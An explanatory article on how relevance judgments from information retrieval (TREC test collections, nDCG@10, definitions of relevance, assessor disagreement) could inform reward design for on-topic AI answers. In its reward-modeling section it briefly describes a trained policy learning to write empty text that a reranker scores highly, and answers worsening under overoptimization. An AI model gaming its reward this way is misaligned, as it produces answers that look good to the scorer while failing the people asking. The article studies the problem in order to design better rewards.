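# Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval as a Guide to Rewarding On-Topic AI Answers

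## Relevance judgments, reward models and what they have in common

A relevance judgment is a recorded label of how well a text meets the need behind a question. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have collected these labels since the 1960s to compare search systems. When developers train a language model by rewarding good answers, part of the reward has to reflect whether an answer fits the question. People cannot read every answer the model writes during training, so a program has to do the scoring. Search researchers have already built several programs to stand in for human judges, and many of them measure how similar two texts are. A similarity score may rank search results well but still be a poor target for training.

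### How researchers build a test collection

The method goes back to the Cranfield experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues ran at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1960s to compare ways of indexing a library. In the first round, a search succeeded only if it found the one document the question was based on. That rule penalized an index for returning other papers that would have been just as useful to the reader, so in the second round people judged whether the papers were relevant. The materials from that round (1,398 abstracts, 225 questions and the judgments) circulated for decades. Researchers call such a fixed set of questions, texts and judgments a test collection, and anyone can use it to score a new search system without going back to the judges.

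The best-known test collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation that began in 1992 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes the usual routine. An assessor, who will later judge the texts for relevance, thinks of something worth finding out, tries a few searches and writes the need down. The write-up has a title of a few words, a one-sentence description and a narrative, a paragraph on what the asker wants and what would count as relevant. In a 2004 example titled "Black Bear Attacks", the narrative also covers what wildlife officials have done to curb the attacks, which the title doesn't mention. Research teams then run their systems, usually on the title alone, and submit ranked lists of texts.

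Nobody can judge millions of texts for every topic, so the assessor judges only a pool of them. The organizers build the pool by taking the top results from each team's list and removing duplicates. They don't tell the assessor which system found which text. Where possible, the assessor is the person who wrote the topic. Each label is that person's opinion, and other assessors often disagree with it.

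Texts outside the pool get no label, and standard scoring programs treat them as not relevant. A new kind of system can therefore score badly because it finds texts that no earlier system had added to the pool. Organizers try to reduce this problem by pooling results from very different systems and from manual searches.

The Deep Learning track, a branch of TREC that started in 2019, is the most useful instance for judging answers to questions. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) describes a collection of 8.8 million passages with a test set of 43 questions. The passages are paragraph-length extracts from web pages, and the questions are ones that people had typed into Microsoft's search engine Bing. Lin and colleagues count 9,260 judgments for the passage task, about 215 per question, of which about 58 are above the lowest grade. The track has kept the same four grades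 for passages, which *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) sets out along with the rule for turning them into a yes or a no:

| Grade | Name | What the passage contains | Relevant in yes/no measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | The exact answer, in a passage devoted to the question | Yes |
| 2 | Highly relevant | An answer, but an unclear one or one hidden among other material | Yes |
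| 1 | Related | Something on the subject, without an answer | No |
| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing to do with the question | No |

Grade 1 makes the scale useful for rewarding on-topic answers because it gives a separate label to text that is on topic but answers nothing. A plain choice between "relevant" and "not relevant" would not distinguish such text from either actual answers or off-topic text. The yes/no cutoff falls between grades 1 and 2, and *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) still puts it there. The wording of the grades does not mention truth.

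### Scoring a ranked list with nDCG@10

To compare systems, researchers turn the grades into one number per ranked list. The main measure in the Deep Learning track is nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts the best passages near the top.

In the formula that Lin and colleagues give, each of the first ten passages gets a gain of 2 to the power of its grade, minus 1, so grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 give gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. The formula then divides each gain by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the passage's position. A passage in first place keeps its whole gain, one in second place keeps 63% of it, and one in tenth place keeps 29%. The sum over the ten places is the discounted cumulative gain. Dividing it by the sum for the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10.

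Suppose the collection holds one Perfectly relevant passage and one Related passage for a question, and a system ranks the Related one first and the Perfectly relevant one second. The list's total gain is 1 + 7 × 0.63 = 5.42. The ideal order would give 7 + 1 × 0.63 = 7.63. The score is 5.42 / 7.63, or 0.71.

Even a gain of 1 for each Related passage adds up. If a collection holds one Perfectly relevant passage and plenty of Related ones, a list of ten Related passages scores 0.43, although none of them answers the question. Under the yes/no cut, the same list would have a precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant) of zero. Whoever writes the formula therefore chooses how much a measure rewards staying on the subject, and the designer of a training reward has to make the same choice.

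### Embeddings and rerankers

Search systems need their own automatic estimate of relevance, since they have to rank texts that nobody has judged. Two designs matter here.

In one design, a model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. The system embeds the question, compares it with the embedding of every passage and returns the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists pictured as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method is fast because the system can embed all the passages before it receives a question. The drawback is that the model processes the question and passage separately, so everything it captures about each must fit into one list of numbers, and the comparison is a single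 multiplication of the two lists.

A reranker reads the question and the passage together and outputs one relevance score. This is slow, so a system typically fetches some candidates with a much faster method and then uses the reranker to reorder them. Reranking can greatly improve quality. In January 2019, a reranker built on Google's language model BERT entered the public leaderboard for MS MARCO, the dataset behind the Deep Learning track. Lin and colleagues report that the leaderboard's measure, which depends on how high the first relevant passage ranks, rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in under a week.

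Current rerankers often use a large language model to grade relevance directly. In *ERANK*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about a question and a passage, then grade the passage with a whole number from 0 to 10. They had found that asking a reasoning model for "yes" or "no", and using its confidence as the score, pushed nearly all scores to one extreme or the other. Switching the same model to the 0–10 scale raised its average nDCG@10 on the Deep Learning questions from 0.609 to 0.661. The finding probably matters for training too, because a model learns little from scores that don't separate a good answer from a slightly better one.

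### How a reward model scores an answer, and how training raises the score

A reward model scores answers, and another model learns to produce answers that score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the standard recipe. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a language model to output a single number for a prompt and an answer, with higher numbers for preferred answers. They usually assume that the gap between two scores determines the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

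The second model is the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. Reinforcement learning trains it roughly as follows. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them, for example 0.2, 1.5, 1.4 and −0.3. The average is 0.7, so the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the answers scoring 1.5 and 1.4 more likely and the other two less likely. It repeats this over many thousands of prompts, using new answers from the updated policy each time. Developers don't have to supply an ideal answer, because the policy can learn from the better answers among its own attempts.

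The reward model is an imperfect copy of human preferences, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training maximizes becomes

average reward − β × drift,

where β is a number that the developers choose. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the policy's own answers. If the starting model would have written some answer 1% of the time and the policy now writes it 50% of the time, that answer contributes the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, to the drift. With β at 0.1, each use of the answer costs 0.39 of reward. The policy will keep the habit only if the reward model scores the answer more than that much above the alternatives. A larger β holds the policy close to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it chase the score further. (Chasing the score too far makes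 answers worse, a failure known as overoptimization.)

For some tasks, developers can skip the learned reward because a program can check the final number in a math problem or run a piece of code. Lambert describes such verifiable rewards as the main area of innovation in this kind of training. Checks like these can rarely establish whether an answer addresses what somebody asked, so a person or a model still has to judge that.

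### Where retrieval and reward modeling line up

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lays out the structure that the two setups share. The search query corresponds to the prompt, and the passage corresponds to the answer. The reranker corresponds to the reward model, because both read two texts together and output one number. The first-stage search system, which proposes the candidates, corresponds to the policy. A developer who has a policy write ten answers and keeps the one with the highest reward is doing what a search engine does when it fetches ten passages and reranks them.

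The analogy has practical uses. Jin and colleagues borrowed training techniques from search, such as learning from a whole ranked list of answers instead of a single pair. They report an average relative improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to everyday instructions, and 13.7% on the harder MixEval-Hard. This is decent evidence that methods for ranking passages also work for ranking answers, but it leaves open whether a relevance score, as opposed to a reward model trained on preferences, makes a good reward.

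The main difference is that a search engine picks from existing texts, while a policy writes new text and is trained to raise its score. The policy's equivalent of a collection is every possible sequence of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^100 sequences of just twenty pieces, against 8.8 million passages in the Deep Learning track. Suppose a reranker gives high scores to a certain kind of empty text. A search engine suffers from this only if the collection contains such a text. A policy can write one by chance, and once that text receives a high score, training makes the policy write more of the same. Web authors also write to rank well in search engines, but they have to guess how pages are scored, whereas a policy is updated using the score of every attempt.

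Existing judgments are also of limited help, because nearly everything a policy writes lies outside any pool and would count as irrelevant under the standard rule for unjudged texts. The reward has to come from a model that extends old judgments to texts unlike those the assessors saw. The size of the score also matters more than in reranking. A reranker only needs to put passages in the right order, but a reward model's score is weighed against the drift penalty, so an answer that scores too far above the others can pull the policy a long way.

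### Five answers about goldfish

The 2019 Deep Learning track included the question "do goldfish grow". Cai and colleagues print it with a passage labeled relevant, which claims that a goldfish grows to the depth of its water. The claim is aquarium lore, and the label doesn't indicate whether it is true. The question is short and has a plain answer, so it suits a comparison of scoring methods. The five answers below were made up for that comparison and don't come from TREC or a model.

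- **A, a restatement of the question:** "Many people wonder: do goldfish grow?"
- **B, a correct short answer:** "Yes, goldfish do grow."
- **C, a false answer in similar words:** "No, goldfish do not grow."
- **D, a long care guide with the answer buried in it:** "Set up the tank a few weeks before you bring your fish home, and run the filter from the first day. Treat tap water to remove chlorine. Choose a bigger tank than you think you need, because goldfish grow and also produce a lot of waste. Feed small amounts once or twice a day and take out whatever the fish leave. Replace part of the water every week, and keep the tank out of direct sunlight."
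- **E, a correct answer that shares no words with the question:** "Yes, these pets get bigger with age."

B and C differ only in "yes", "no" and "not", yet one is right and the other wrong. A contains the whole question but gives the asker no information. E answers the question without repeating it, though the reader needs the question to know which pets E means. D is harder to judge, because a new owner might prefer it to B, but someone who wanted a yes or no would have to search for it.

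## Deciding what counts as an on-topic answer

Whether the goldfish care guide is a better answer than a bare "yes" depends on the assessor's instructions. Whoever writes them needs a definition of relevance, and information scientists have proposed dozens. In 1975 Tefko Saracevic, who wrote several of the main reviews of the subject, noticed that these definitions share a pattern: relevance is a measure of some kind of match between a text and a request, according to some judge. More than thirty years later, Saracevic (2007) found that almost every definition still fit that pattern.

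The pattern is useful for a labeling guide because it lists the choices the writer has to make. These are whether the match is one of subject, logic or practical use, whether the request means the typed words or the problem that led someone to type them, and whether the judge is the asker, a stranger or a program.

Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, surveyed about 160 papers and divided the options more finely. An assessor can judge a document, a stand-in such as its abstract, or the information a reader takes from it. The assessor can compare it with the asker's problem, the need as the asker perceives it, the request in ordinary language, or the query typed into the system. The comparison can cover the topic, the task, the context (such as what the asker already knows), or any mix of these, for seven possible combinations. That makes 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds of relevance, before counting time.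 Mizzaro includes time because a text that doesn't help today may help next week.

Nobody needs 84 labels, but the scheme shows how easy it is to make the mistake of asking assessors how well an answer solves the asker's problem while showing them only the typed question. It also shows a trade-off, because the closer a kind of relevance comes to the asker's real problem, the harder it is to measure. Mizzaro cites David Ellis, who called this the paradox of relevance in 1984.

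### Matching the subject

Topical relevance is the least demanding standard, since a text only has to be about the subject of the question. The main argument for it is that a stranger can judge it without knowing who asked or why. Robert Fairthorne, an early information scientist, went further in 1963 and wanted judges to look only at the words of the document and the request. As Mizzaro summarizes the argument, if judges consider the individual user, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. This is a problem for a labeling guide because an assessor who is free to imagine any asker can justify any grade.

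The drawback of judging by subject alone is that a text can be about goldfish growth even if the reader learns nothing from it. Answer A, for example, is on the subject but only restates the question.

### Matching the logic of the question

William Cooper proposed a much stricter test in 1971, based on logical consequence. It starts by turning a yes/no question into two statements, here "goldfish grow" and "goldfish do not grow". A sentence in the collection is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of sentences that implies one of the two statements. "Minimal" means that the set no longer implies the statement if any one sentence is missing. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is. In symbols, adapted from Mizzaro's, a sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if there is a set *M* such that

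*s* ∈ *M*, *M* ⊨ *r*, and *M* without *s* ⊭ *r*,

where ⊨ means "implies".

Suppose a collection contains the sentences "Goldfish belong to the carp family" and "All fish in the carp family grow". Both are relevant to whether goldfish grow, because together they imply the answer and neither does alone. They still imply it if "Many goldfish are orange" is added, but they also imply it without that sentence, so Cooper's minimality condition makes the sentence irrelevant. Without this condition, every sentence in the collection would count as relevant.

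The definition separates answers from chatter, and it counts evidence as relevant even when it works only in combination. But many questions ("How do I look after a goldfish?") don't reduce to a statement and its denial. The test also fails when a collection contradicts itself, as the web does. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so two pages that disagree about whether Paris has a zoo would together imply that goldfish grow, and both would count as relevant. Finally, the test doesn't consider whether a sentence is true, so the false answer C, which implies "goldfish do not grow", is exactly as relevant as the correct answer B.

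### Matching the person who asked

In 1973, Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught at Berkeley's library school, tried to improve on Cooper's definition. According to Mizzaro, Wilson's situational relevance takes into account the asker's situation, goals and existing information. It also allows a statement to be relevant if it only makes an answer more likely. "My cousin's goldfish outgrew two tanks" can count for this reason, even though it proves nothing about goldfish in general.

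White (2019), in *Patrick Wilson*, explains that Wilson preferred descriptions of what a text could do for a reader to neutral descriptions of its subject. But Wilson had little hope of getting them, because somebody would first have to evaluate every text for that purpose. A labeling guide requires similar work, because it has to supply a situation along with each question. Borlund (2003), in *The concept of relevance in IR*, stresses that relevance is dynamic as well as multidimensional. An asker's situation or need can change during a search, so a label that was right for the first question may be wrong by the third.

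Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, also focused on the user, arguing that the user's own sense of how much the results were worth would be a near-ideal measure if it could be quantified. In Part II (1973), Cooper suggested measuring this worth by what users would have been willing to give up, in dollars for example, to use the system. Utility in this sense depends on accuracy, credibility and recency as well as subject. Cooper conceded that the procedure was impractical and offered compromises.

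There is a deeper difficulty, which is that the asker may be wrong about the value of an answer. Someone who believes answer C would gladly have paid for it. Dagobert Soergel replied to Cooper in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976) that utility should mean an improvement in how well the user performs a task. That seems right for factual questions, although it makes labels more expensive, because someone has to find out what happened after the asker read the answer. (How often satisfied users have in fact been well served is an empirical question.)

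Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, based relevance on what happens in the reader's mind. He drew on a theory of conversation from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's *Précis of Relevance Communication and Cognition* (1987). In their theory, information is relevant if it can produce cognitive effects, such as a new or changed belief. It is more relevant when it produces more effects and takes less effort to process. In an example from The Noisy Channel's *I'd like to have an argument please* (2011), a blog post on search, Mary asks Bill whether he would like to come for a run, and Bill replies, "I'm resting today." Mary learns that the answer is no, even though the reply doesn't mention running.

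Harter wanted the same latitude for documents. Saracevic describes how Harter took research problems of personal interest and showed that articles on other subjects could bear on them. Harter rejected topical relevance outright because it ignores the user. A reward designer might like that Harter's definition has a built-in penalty for long-windedness. But the definition depends on one reader's state of mind at one moment. Once someone has read a passage, a second copy has almost no effect on them, so a stored label soon goes out of date. Saracevic adds that nobody had tested Harter's version and that the theory behind it rested on invented conversations. Fairthorne's objection applies here too, since any given text might change some reader's beliefs.

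### Saracevic's list of kinds

Saracevic's own approach was to stop looking for a single correct definition. Saracevic (1975), in *Relevance*, treated relevance as a measure of how effective the contact is between a source and a destination. People disagree, on this view, because they are looking at different parts of the same exchange. The 2007 review sorts the results into five kinds, with a test for each:

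- System relevance is the match that a program computes between query and text, and the test is how well the program infers relevance compared with other programs.
- Topical relevance depends on whether the text is about the subject.
- Cognitive relevance depends on whether the text is informative, new and of good quality, given what the user knows.
- Situational relevance depends on whether it helps with a decision or a problem.
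- Affective relevance depends on whether it leaves the user satisfied or with a sense of success.

The list is useful for checking what a guide has left out. It can't serve as the guide itself because the kinds often conflict, and it has no rule for resolving those conflicts. The form also has to leave out system relevance, because if assessors copied a program's score, their labels could no longer be used to judge whether the program was any good.

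### TREC's imaginary report

TREC's organizers needed a working definition of relevance that assessors could apply thousands of times. They asked assessors to imagine writing a report on the topic and to judge a whole document relevant if they would use any information from it, however little. Information counted even if it had already appeared in other documents.

NIST modeled the early TREC tasks on the work of an analyst who has to write up a subject and must not miss much, so a low bar for relevance made sense. The imaginary report also gives all assessors the same concrete task, so they don't have to guess at a stranger's circumstances. Judging each document separately keeps the labels reusable. If repeated information didn't count, a label would depend on what the assessor had read earlier, and it would be wrong for any system that returned the documents in another order.

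Saracevic's *Relevance reconsidered* (1996) places TREC in a "systems" tradition whose main weakness is that it takes nothing from the user except the query. This is a little harsh, since TREC's narratives do describe what the asker wants. But TREC's fixed task, writing a report, creates a problem for anyone who grades answers, because a report writer is happy to search a long page for one useful sentence, while someone who asked a short question usually isn't. The Deep Learning track's grades partly correct for this, since an answer hidden among other material can't get the top grade.

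### How the five goldfish answers fare

The verdicts in the table apply to an asker who is about to buy a tank, doesn't know whether goldfish grow, and believes everything in the answer. They also depend on the assessor reading each answer together with the question, so that "these pets" in answer E means goldfish.

| Definition | A: restates the question | B: correct and short | C: false | D: long guide | E: correct, in other words |
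|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cooper's logical relevance | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wilson's situational relevance | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cooper's utility, by the asker's estimate | None | High | High | Highest | High |
| Soergel's task performance | None | Some | Harmful | Highest | Some |
| Harter's psychological relevance | Very low | High | High | More effect, but more effort | High |
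| TREC's imaginary report | Fail | Pass | Pass, unless the assessor spots the error | Pass | Pass |

These answers score the same on topical relevance. A loses marks under every other definition, so a guide that requires even slightly more than a match on subject will penalize an empty restatement.

The column for answer C is worrying because only Soergel's definition, which depends on what happens when the asker acts on the answer, reliably counts it as bad. Sperber and Wilson later counted only positive effects, which would exclude false beliefs, but an assessor then has to know which beliefs are false. A guide meant to reward true answers has to make truth an explicit criterion.

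How good answer D is depends on who asks. It is the best of the five for the tank buyer, because it recommends a bigger tank, but the worst of the three correct answers for someone settling a bet. The verdict on D therefore differs between the two people under utility, task performance and psychological relevance. Wilson's situational relevance also takes the asker's goals into account, but a text passes if it makes one answer more likely, so D passes for both people, as it does under logical relevance and the TREC test.

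B and E get practically the same verdict in every row. If an automatic score rates them very differently, it is probably measuring wording.

### When the best answer departs from the question

Most of these definitions come from library and document search, where it is reasonable to assume that a question should be answered as asked. That assumption fails for some of the questions people ask AI models. The four examples here are invented.

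The best answer to "Why do goldfish have a three-second memory?" corrects the premise, because goldfish can remember things for months. This correction can fail Cooper's logical test. A "why" question breaks down into statements such as "goldfish have a three-second memory because their brains are small", and the correction implies none of them. It passes only if the guide lists "the premise is false" among the possible answers. It could also get a low Deep Learning grade, because a literal-minded assessor could decide that the text gives no reason and is only Related. It would score poorly on affective relevance if the asker disliked it. The correction does well under the other definitions, and best under Harter's, because it overturns a belief in a few words. Patrick Wilson would probably have approved of it too. White quotes his description of a good adviser, who understands the asker's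 purpose but might also suggest that it is unattainable.

"How big a tank do I need?" can't be answered well without knowing which fish will live in it, so the right response is "For what kind of fish, and how many?" This response fails Cooper's logical test because a question asserts nothing and so implies nothing, and it fails the TREC test because it contains nothing to put in a report. It passes under topical relevance, but so does the useless answer A, which also contains a question. An assessor judging by utility or task performance can reach the right verdict only by seeing the rest of the conversation, because the user doesn't benefit until the next answer. As Saracevic describes it, the broadest part of Borlund's framework covers this case because it links judgments of situational relevance to how a need develops during an interactive search, but an assessor who grades one reply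 at a time can't apply it.

Refusals are harder to judge. Suppose someone asks how to poison the fish in a neighbor's pond without getting caught, and the model declines. Definitions based on usefulness to the asker give the worst results. Under Cooper's utility, Soergel's task performance and Wilson's situational relevance, working instructions would get top marks and the refusal would get almost nothing. The refusal also fails the logical test and the TREC test. Under topical relevance, it passes if it mentions the fish and is marked down if it is a bare "I can't help with that", although the mention makes no difference to anyone. These definitions relate a text only to a question or to the person asking, so they don't account for harm to the neighbor. Saracevic allows that situational relevance might extend to social and cultural factors, but only mentions this in a list, without giving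 a rule an assessor could follow. A guide therefore needs a separate rule for justified refusals, which assessors apply before judging relevance.

Finally, someone asks whether vinegar removes limescale from a fish tank. A good answer is yes, followed by a warning never to mix vinegar with bleach, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The whole answer passes both the logical test and the TREC test, because each requires only one relevant sentence. The warning alone is not relevant under Cooper's logical definition, so it would count as padding if a guide required grading sentence by sentence. It would also be a digression under a strict topical test. Under situational relevance, task performance and Harter's definition, the warning is valuable to a reader who keeps bleach at home and doesn't know the danger, but only adds length for a reader who already knows it well. This is the one case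 where definitions centered on the asker clearly do better, although they rely on facts about the asker that the assessor may not have.

### One label or several

A reward designer can ask assessors for a single relevance grade or for separate labels, such as whether the answer is on the subject, answers the question, is complete and is correct. One argument for a single grade is that training needs a single number in the end. A single grade is also cheaper to collect, and it lets the assessor weigh an answer's faults against each other.

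Each format misses a distinction among the goldfish answers. On the Deep Learning scale, B would get a 3 and D a 2, because the answer in D is hard to find. C would also get a 3 if nobody checked whether it was correct. With the four separate labels, C fails on correctness, which distinguishes it from B. But B and D get identical marks, so a designer who cares about brevity needs a fifth label.

Separate labels for topicality and correctness look better on balance, mainly because they call for different skills. Any careful reader can tell whether an answer is on topic, but judging whether it is correct takes an expert or a reliable source. White reports Wilson's observation that librarians who looked up facts for the public typically stopped once they had apparently found an answer, and almost never checked it against a second source. Independent checks quite often showed the answers to be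 wrong. An assessor with a minute per answer is in much the same position, and a single grade would hide how little the answer's correctness had been checked.

Soergel later proposed a nested scheme that suggests an order for the labels. As Saracevic summarizes it, a text is topically relevant if it can help answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells the user something new. Assessors could save work by stopping at the first label a response fails to meet. Harter's side of the debate would object that a text can be useful without being on topic. The bleach warning is a mild example. The first label should therefore cover the subject of the asker's problem, not just the words of the question. Clarifying questions and refusals need their own branch, so that an assessor first decides whether a direct answer was appropriate, and then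 whether the response gives one.

The designer also has to decide whether each label is a minimum to meet or a quantity to increase. In search, Bill Maron and John Kuhns argued as early as 1960 that relevance is not a yes/no matter, and a ranking needs some way to put good texts above fair ones. Training, however, pushes the policy toward more of whatever the reward measures, and it is hard to see what being "more on the subject" than answer B could mean. An answer that repeated "goldfish" and "grow" in every sentence might qualify, but it would be worse. Completeness does come in degrees, but increasing it without limit turns answer B into answer D.

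Being on the subject is therefore better treated as a minimum requirement, and so is correctness, at least for short factual answers. Averaging four yes/no labels would give the false answer C a reward of 0.75, while requiring correctness would give it 0.

A minimum gives the policy nothing to learn from when all its attempts fall on the same side of the cutoff. If every answer to a prompt is off the subject, they all score zero, and training can't favor the one that came closest. One compromise is a score that rises up to the cutoff and stays flat above it. Above the cutoff, training should reward usefulness to the asker, but Ellis's paradox applies fully here because usefulness is also what assessors are least able to label.

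## Measuring how much assessors disagree and what it changes

The first attempt to compare search systems with relevance judgments ended because the judges couldn't agree. In the early 1950s, two organizations with competing indexing methods each indexed the same 15,000 documents, ran 98 requests and judged the results. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, recounts that each group then reconsidered the documents only the other had accepted, and they still agreed on only 30.9%. Most later projects used one assessor per question, which hid any disagreement. A developer who trains a reward on such labels is relying on one person's opinion of each question, so it helps to know how much a second person's labels would differ and what that would change.

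### Overlap, kappa and Kendall's tau

Suppose two assessors label the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: relevant** | 20 | 15 |
| **First assessor: not relevant** | 10 | 55 |

The two assessors give the same label to 75 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 0.75. Overlap leaves out the 55 answers that neither calls relevant and divides the 20 that both call relevant by the 45 that at least one does, which gives 0.44.

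Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. The first assessor calls 35% of the answers relevant and the second calls 30% relevant. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "relevant" for 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of answers and "not relevant" for 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5%. They would agree on 56% of the answers without reading any of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond it:

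(0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43.

This version, for two assessors, is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more.

Easy cases affect the three numbers differently. If the assessors also label 900 answers about football and both reject them all, raw agreement rises to 0.975 and kappa to 0.60, while overlap stays at 0.44. High raw agreement may therefore mean only that most of the texts were plainly off the subject.

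Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, usually rankings of search systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems gives a tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. One such swap lowers tau less when there are more systems. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.938 means that the two rankings order about 16 of them differently.

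### Relabeling the older collections

Saracevic found only seven studies of whether disagreement changes the outcome of a search test. The earliest was Lesk and Salton's *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (1968). Eight people wrote 48 queries between them and judged 1,268 library science abstracts against their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries that someone else had written. The two sets of labels agreed on 30% of the relevant documents. Yet three search techniques ranked in the same order whichever set the researchers used. The order also stayed the same when they counted a document as relevant only if both judges accepted it, and when they counted it if either did.

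Robert Burgin's 1992 study used 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 queries. Its four sets of labels came from the queries' author, nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Overall agreement was 40%. Burgin compared six ways of representing the documents. When he averaged performance over all the queries, he found no noticeable differences between the label sets, but he found many for individual queries.

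In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) argued that search researchers could no longer assume that disagreement was harmless. Ellen Voorhees of NIST then tested the assumption at TREC's scale in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 1998, 2000). For each of 49 topics from the fourth TREC, two extra assessors judged up to 200 documents that the topic's author had called relevant and up to 200 that the author had rejected. For the sixth TREC, Voorhees used labels from a University of Waterloo team, which had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry.

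Summaries of Voorhees's results quote overlaps from 0.30 to 0.49, partly because they compare different groups of assessors. On the first set of topics, the topic author's overlap with the two extra assessors was 0.421 and 0.494. Overlap among all three people was 0.30, because a document counts as shared only if all three judge it relevant. The overlap between the Waterloo and TREC labels was 0.33.

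Even the pairwise figures are probably too high for the full pools. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the extra assessors saw 91% of the documents the author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected, so they never saw most of the rejected documents that they would have accepted. When the judgments are scaled up to the whole pool, the two overlaps fall to about 0.295 and 0.350. By the same estimates, raw agreement between the author and the first extra assessor is about 91%, because both would have rejected 87% of the pool.

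The rankings hardly changed when Voorhees scored 33 systems with many different combinations of the labels. The average tau between the resulting rankings was 0.938. The lowest was 0.841, according to Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012) in *Overview of EIREX 2010*. Results were similar with other questions, measures and groups of assessors.

This doesn't fully answer Harter, who had dismissed the earlier studies for ignoring the circumstances of real users. There is also some evidence that it matters who the assessors are. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) cites work from 2008 in which using assessors with a different task and different expertise significantly changed comparisons between search engines. The safest reading is that one trained assessor can stand in for another with similar training, which leaves open whether either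 can stand in for the public.

### Relabeling the Deep Learning questions

The Deep Learning questions have short passages, four grades and no narrative, so assessors can disagree much more than on the older TREC topics. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) relabeled the 2019 set in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* to find out whether the old result still held.

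Eight retrieval researchers took part, with two assigned to each of the 43 questions. They relabeled every passage originally graded 1 or more, plus a sample of those graded 0. They had the original grade definitions but not the original labels. Each judged about 1,125 passages on average. The ranges below cover the four pairs of annotators.

| Comparison | Four grades | Relevant or not |
|---|---|---|
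| Overlap between original and new labels | 0.11–0.19 | 0.45–0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa between original and new labels | 0.11–0.19 | 0.28–0.31 |
| Cohen's kappa between the two new annotators | 0.19–0.27 | 0.34–0.47 |

For yes-or-no judgments, overlap is about what Voorhees found. The reported overlap on four grades is much lower, but it equals the four-grade kappa for every pair of annotators. That is unlikely for two different measures, so one set of numbers may be a copying error. Either way, agreement on the exact grade was poor, and the new annotators agreed better with each other than with the original assessors.

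The system rankings still changed little. Rankings from the new annotators' labels alone had an average tau of 0.88 with the official ranking, and label sets that mixed old and new gave 0.90. Both values are a little below Voorhees's 0.938 and correspond to 5% or 6% of system pairs changing order.

Rankers built directly on large language models, or distilled from them (trained to copy their output), shifted the most in the ranking under the new labels. Those that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. This fits Parry and colleagues' earlier suspicion that years of work on one popular collection would tune rankers to the opinions of its assessors, but it doesn't prove it. The GPT-4o rankers were steadier when they started from a better list of candidates, which suggests that they are sensitive to the order of the passages they receive. And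 RankZephyr, a ranker distilled from OpenAI's models, often rose under the new labels.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Parry and colleagues asked each annotator to write a narrative for each question, which shows where their interpretations differed. One question was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty in speaking caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles). One annotator imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knows the terms and needs only the specific types linked to the condition, and this annotator rejected nearly every passage. Fleiss' kappa across the old and new labels was 0.06, barely better than chance.

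Both readings are sensible and fit the typed words equally well. More careful assessors would still disagree, because each was judging a different question.

Agreement was almost as low on the question "is cdg airport in main paris", about Charles de Gaulle airport, with a kappa of 0.08. Here the annotators understood the question in much the same way, and both reserved the top grade for a concise statement of the distance or travel time. They disagreed about partial credit. One gave it for other travel details, such as costs, while the other gave it for any passage that placed the airport in relation to Paris. Many passages mention in passing that the airport is near the city, so this small difference changed a lot of labels.

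Unclear grade boundaries also showed up in a pilot on ten questions. The original assessors had given grade 3 to 1.5% of passages and grade 2 to 31%. The new annotators gave grade 3 to 12% and grade 2 to 11%, and they reported trouble telling a relevant text from a highly relevant one. Demeester and colleagues report that disagreement is especially strong at the top grades, although they cite another study that found it mainly at lower grades. Disagreement at the top is a problem for a reward because late in training most of a policy's answers should be near the top grades.

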